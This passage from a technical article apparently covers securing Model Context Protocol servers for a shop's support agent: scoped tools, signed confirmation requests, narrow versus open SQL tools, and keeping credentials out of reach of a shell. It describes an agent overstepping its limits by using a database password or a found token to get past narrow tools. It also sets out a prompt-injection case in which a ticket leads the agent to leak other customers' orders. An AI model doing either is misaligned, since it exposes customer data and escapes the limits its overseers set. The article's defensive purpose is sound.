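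The specification doesn't allow the tool list to vary by connection or change as a side effect of an earlier call, so a server can't hide `cancel_order` until the model has looked up an order. Any limit on which tools are listed is tied to the token, which normally remains valid after the task ends.

The server has to check the caller's permission again when a call arrives, since a client can send the name of a tool that wasn't on its list. Apollo's server has a setting that requires particular scopes for each tool, and it can refuse a call whose token lacks them. But the server accepts unknown tool names in this setting without a warning. If a developer renames `CancelOrder` and forgets to update the setting, only the server's general scope requirement applies to the renamed tool.

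### Confirmation from the server

A host knows the arguments of a call, but the server can find out what they'll do. In the shop with the refund trigger, the host's prompt for `flag_order` shows an order number and a reason, and nothing about a payment. The server can look up the order before making any change and return this interim result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
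    "confirm_refund": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Flag order 4471 and refund $38.50 to Dana Reid?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "signed-text-from-the-server"
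}
```

The client repeats the call with the employee's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. If the client never repeats the call, the order stays as it was.

The server doesn't have to remember anything between the two calls, because `requestState` can carry whatever the server needs. That makes the field a target for tampering. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the field as if an attacker controlled it. If the field affects authorisation, the server must protect it, for example by signing it with a secret key, and reject any altered copy.

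The specification also recommends including the signed-in user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest of the important arguments (a short fingerprint that changes if they do) in the protected text. Without the digest, a faulty or malicious client could ask the employee about order 4471 and then send the answer back with order 4502.

These checks tie an answer to one user and one set of arguments, but they don't prevent a client from reusing it before it expires. Repeating `flag_order` is harmless because of the condition in its SQL. A tool that pays a refund directly would need to record which answers it had already used.

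A server can request confirmation even when the user has given a tool standing approval in the host. For example, if the employee has chosen "always allow" for `flag_order`, the server can still ask about every refund above $20. The developer can set that threshold using facts the host doesn't have, such as the order's total, and so keep the questions rare enough for people to read them.

The method depends on the client, because a server is only allowed to ask a question in a form the client has declared it supports. Cloudflare's software for building agents gained the ability to answer these questions only in July 2026, according to the company's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026). If the client can't ask the user, the server has to refuse the call or run it without confirmation. The consent setting in AWS's command-line server also depends on host support.

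The answer may also have come from software rather than a person. Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput*, a reference page for programmers who use Claude's agent software, describes a hook that accepts or declines these questions automatically. The signature on `requestState` shows that the server asked about order 4471, but not that the employee read the question.

For larger payments, the shop could use the protocol's URL mode, in which the host prompts the user to open a web page. The employee would sign in to the shop's own site and confirm the refund there. A hook could accept the request to open the page but couldn't complete the sign-in, unless the agent also controlled a browser where the employee was already signed in.

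### Do narrow tools prevent harm?

The case for narrow tools rests mainly on what their parameters can't express. Microsoft's posts on SQL MCP Server don't report a test of how often the server prevents harm. The comparisons by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues and by Rai scored agents on completed tasks and cost, so they don't answer this question either. An experiment could test this by giving the same agent narrow and general-purpose tools under the same account, planting instructions in some of the data, and counting leaks and unwanted changes as well as completed tasks.

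Several narrow tools can also give broad access when combined. Suppose the support agent has two more tools, `read_ticket(ticket_id)` and `reply_to_ticket(ticket_id, text)`. In a ticket, a customer tells the agent to look up the employee's other cases and paste the details into the reply. Each call is within its tool's authority, but together the calls could send the customer information about 24 other orders. The route is the same as in the Supabase demonstration, although `get_order` exposes only four columns of those orders and no access tokens.

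The developer can close this route by replacing the reply tool with `send_status(order_id)`. The server would write the message and look up the recipient, so planted instructions could at worst cause it to send customers updates on their own orders. Employees sometimes need to write something more personal, so the shop could keep `reply_to_ticket` but require approval for each call. The approval prompt would show a message to a customer, which a support employee can judge much better than a SQL query.

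A host could also decide when to require approval based on what the agent has already read. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a possible annotation for tools that return untrusted content. After the agent used such a tool, the host could require approval for any tool that sends information out. This would catch combinations of tools from different servers, whose developers may not know about each other. It would still depend on accurate annotations.

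### A shell in the same session

Narrow tools provide little protection if the agent can reach the same credential another way. Suppose a developer at the shop connects a coding agent to a server with only `get_order` and `flag_order`, but the agent also has a shell, and the database password is in a settings file on the same machine. The agent can still read the file, start PostgreSQL's command-line client and run any query that account is permitted to run. The agent in the PocketOS incident similarly used a token it found in an unrelated file.

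An agent doesn't need to be malicious to do this. If `get_order` can't answer a question, a capable model may use the password just to finish the task. The maintainers write on their blog that an unrestricted shell creates a risk of data theft whether it came from an MCP server or was part of the host.

The remedy is to keep the credential where the shell can't read it. The shop can run the MCP server on another machine, store the database password there, and have employees sign in to the server. The agent's machine may then hold an access token for the server, but the token permits only calls to the narrow tools. This works well for the support agent, which can also run in a host without a shell.

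Keeping an approval narrow is harder for developers, who often need both a shell and a database password. Narrow tools can still reduce mistakes and leave a clearer record of what the agent did, but the password determines what the agent can do to the database. Giving the agent a password for a test database is safer than giving it two narrow tools and a password for the live one.

### Work that needs open queries

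Some work requires queries that nobody can write in advance. A developer investigating a fault may run twenty queries, each depending on the result of the last, and never use them again. An analyst looking for patterns in refunds doesn't know beforehand which columns matter. Writing a tool for each query would take longer than doing the work.

Suppliers of narrow tools accept that general ones have uses. Nixon recommends generated SQL for development, and also for exploring data if people investigate what they find further instead of basing decisions on it. Google's Toolbox includes ready-made tools that run any SQL, but its documentation describes them as "typically only safe when a developer is in the loop" and recommends custom tools for agents in production. But Google also offers `execute_sql` in its hosted server for Cloud SQL databases, where one call can contain several statements,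 according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*.

The shop can keep the open-ended tool, `execute_sql`, on a separate server with its own read-only account. That server could query a nightly copy of the database that leaves out customers' names and addresses. In hosts that save approvals by server and tool, a standing approval of this `execute_sql` wouldn't extend to the live system. Only the manager and the analysts would install the server.

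They should also use it in a separate session from the live tools. If both are available at once, the agent could read something from the copy and send it out through `reply_to_ticket`. The copy may be up to a day old, so a question about this morning's refunds still needs a tool on the live server. The query log can help the developer decide which tools to add. If the manager runs the supplier query every Monday, for example, it's worth making into a separate tool.
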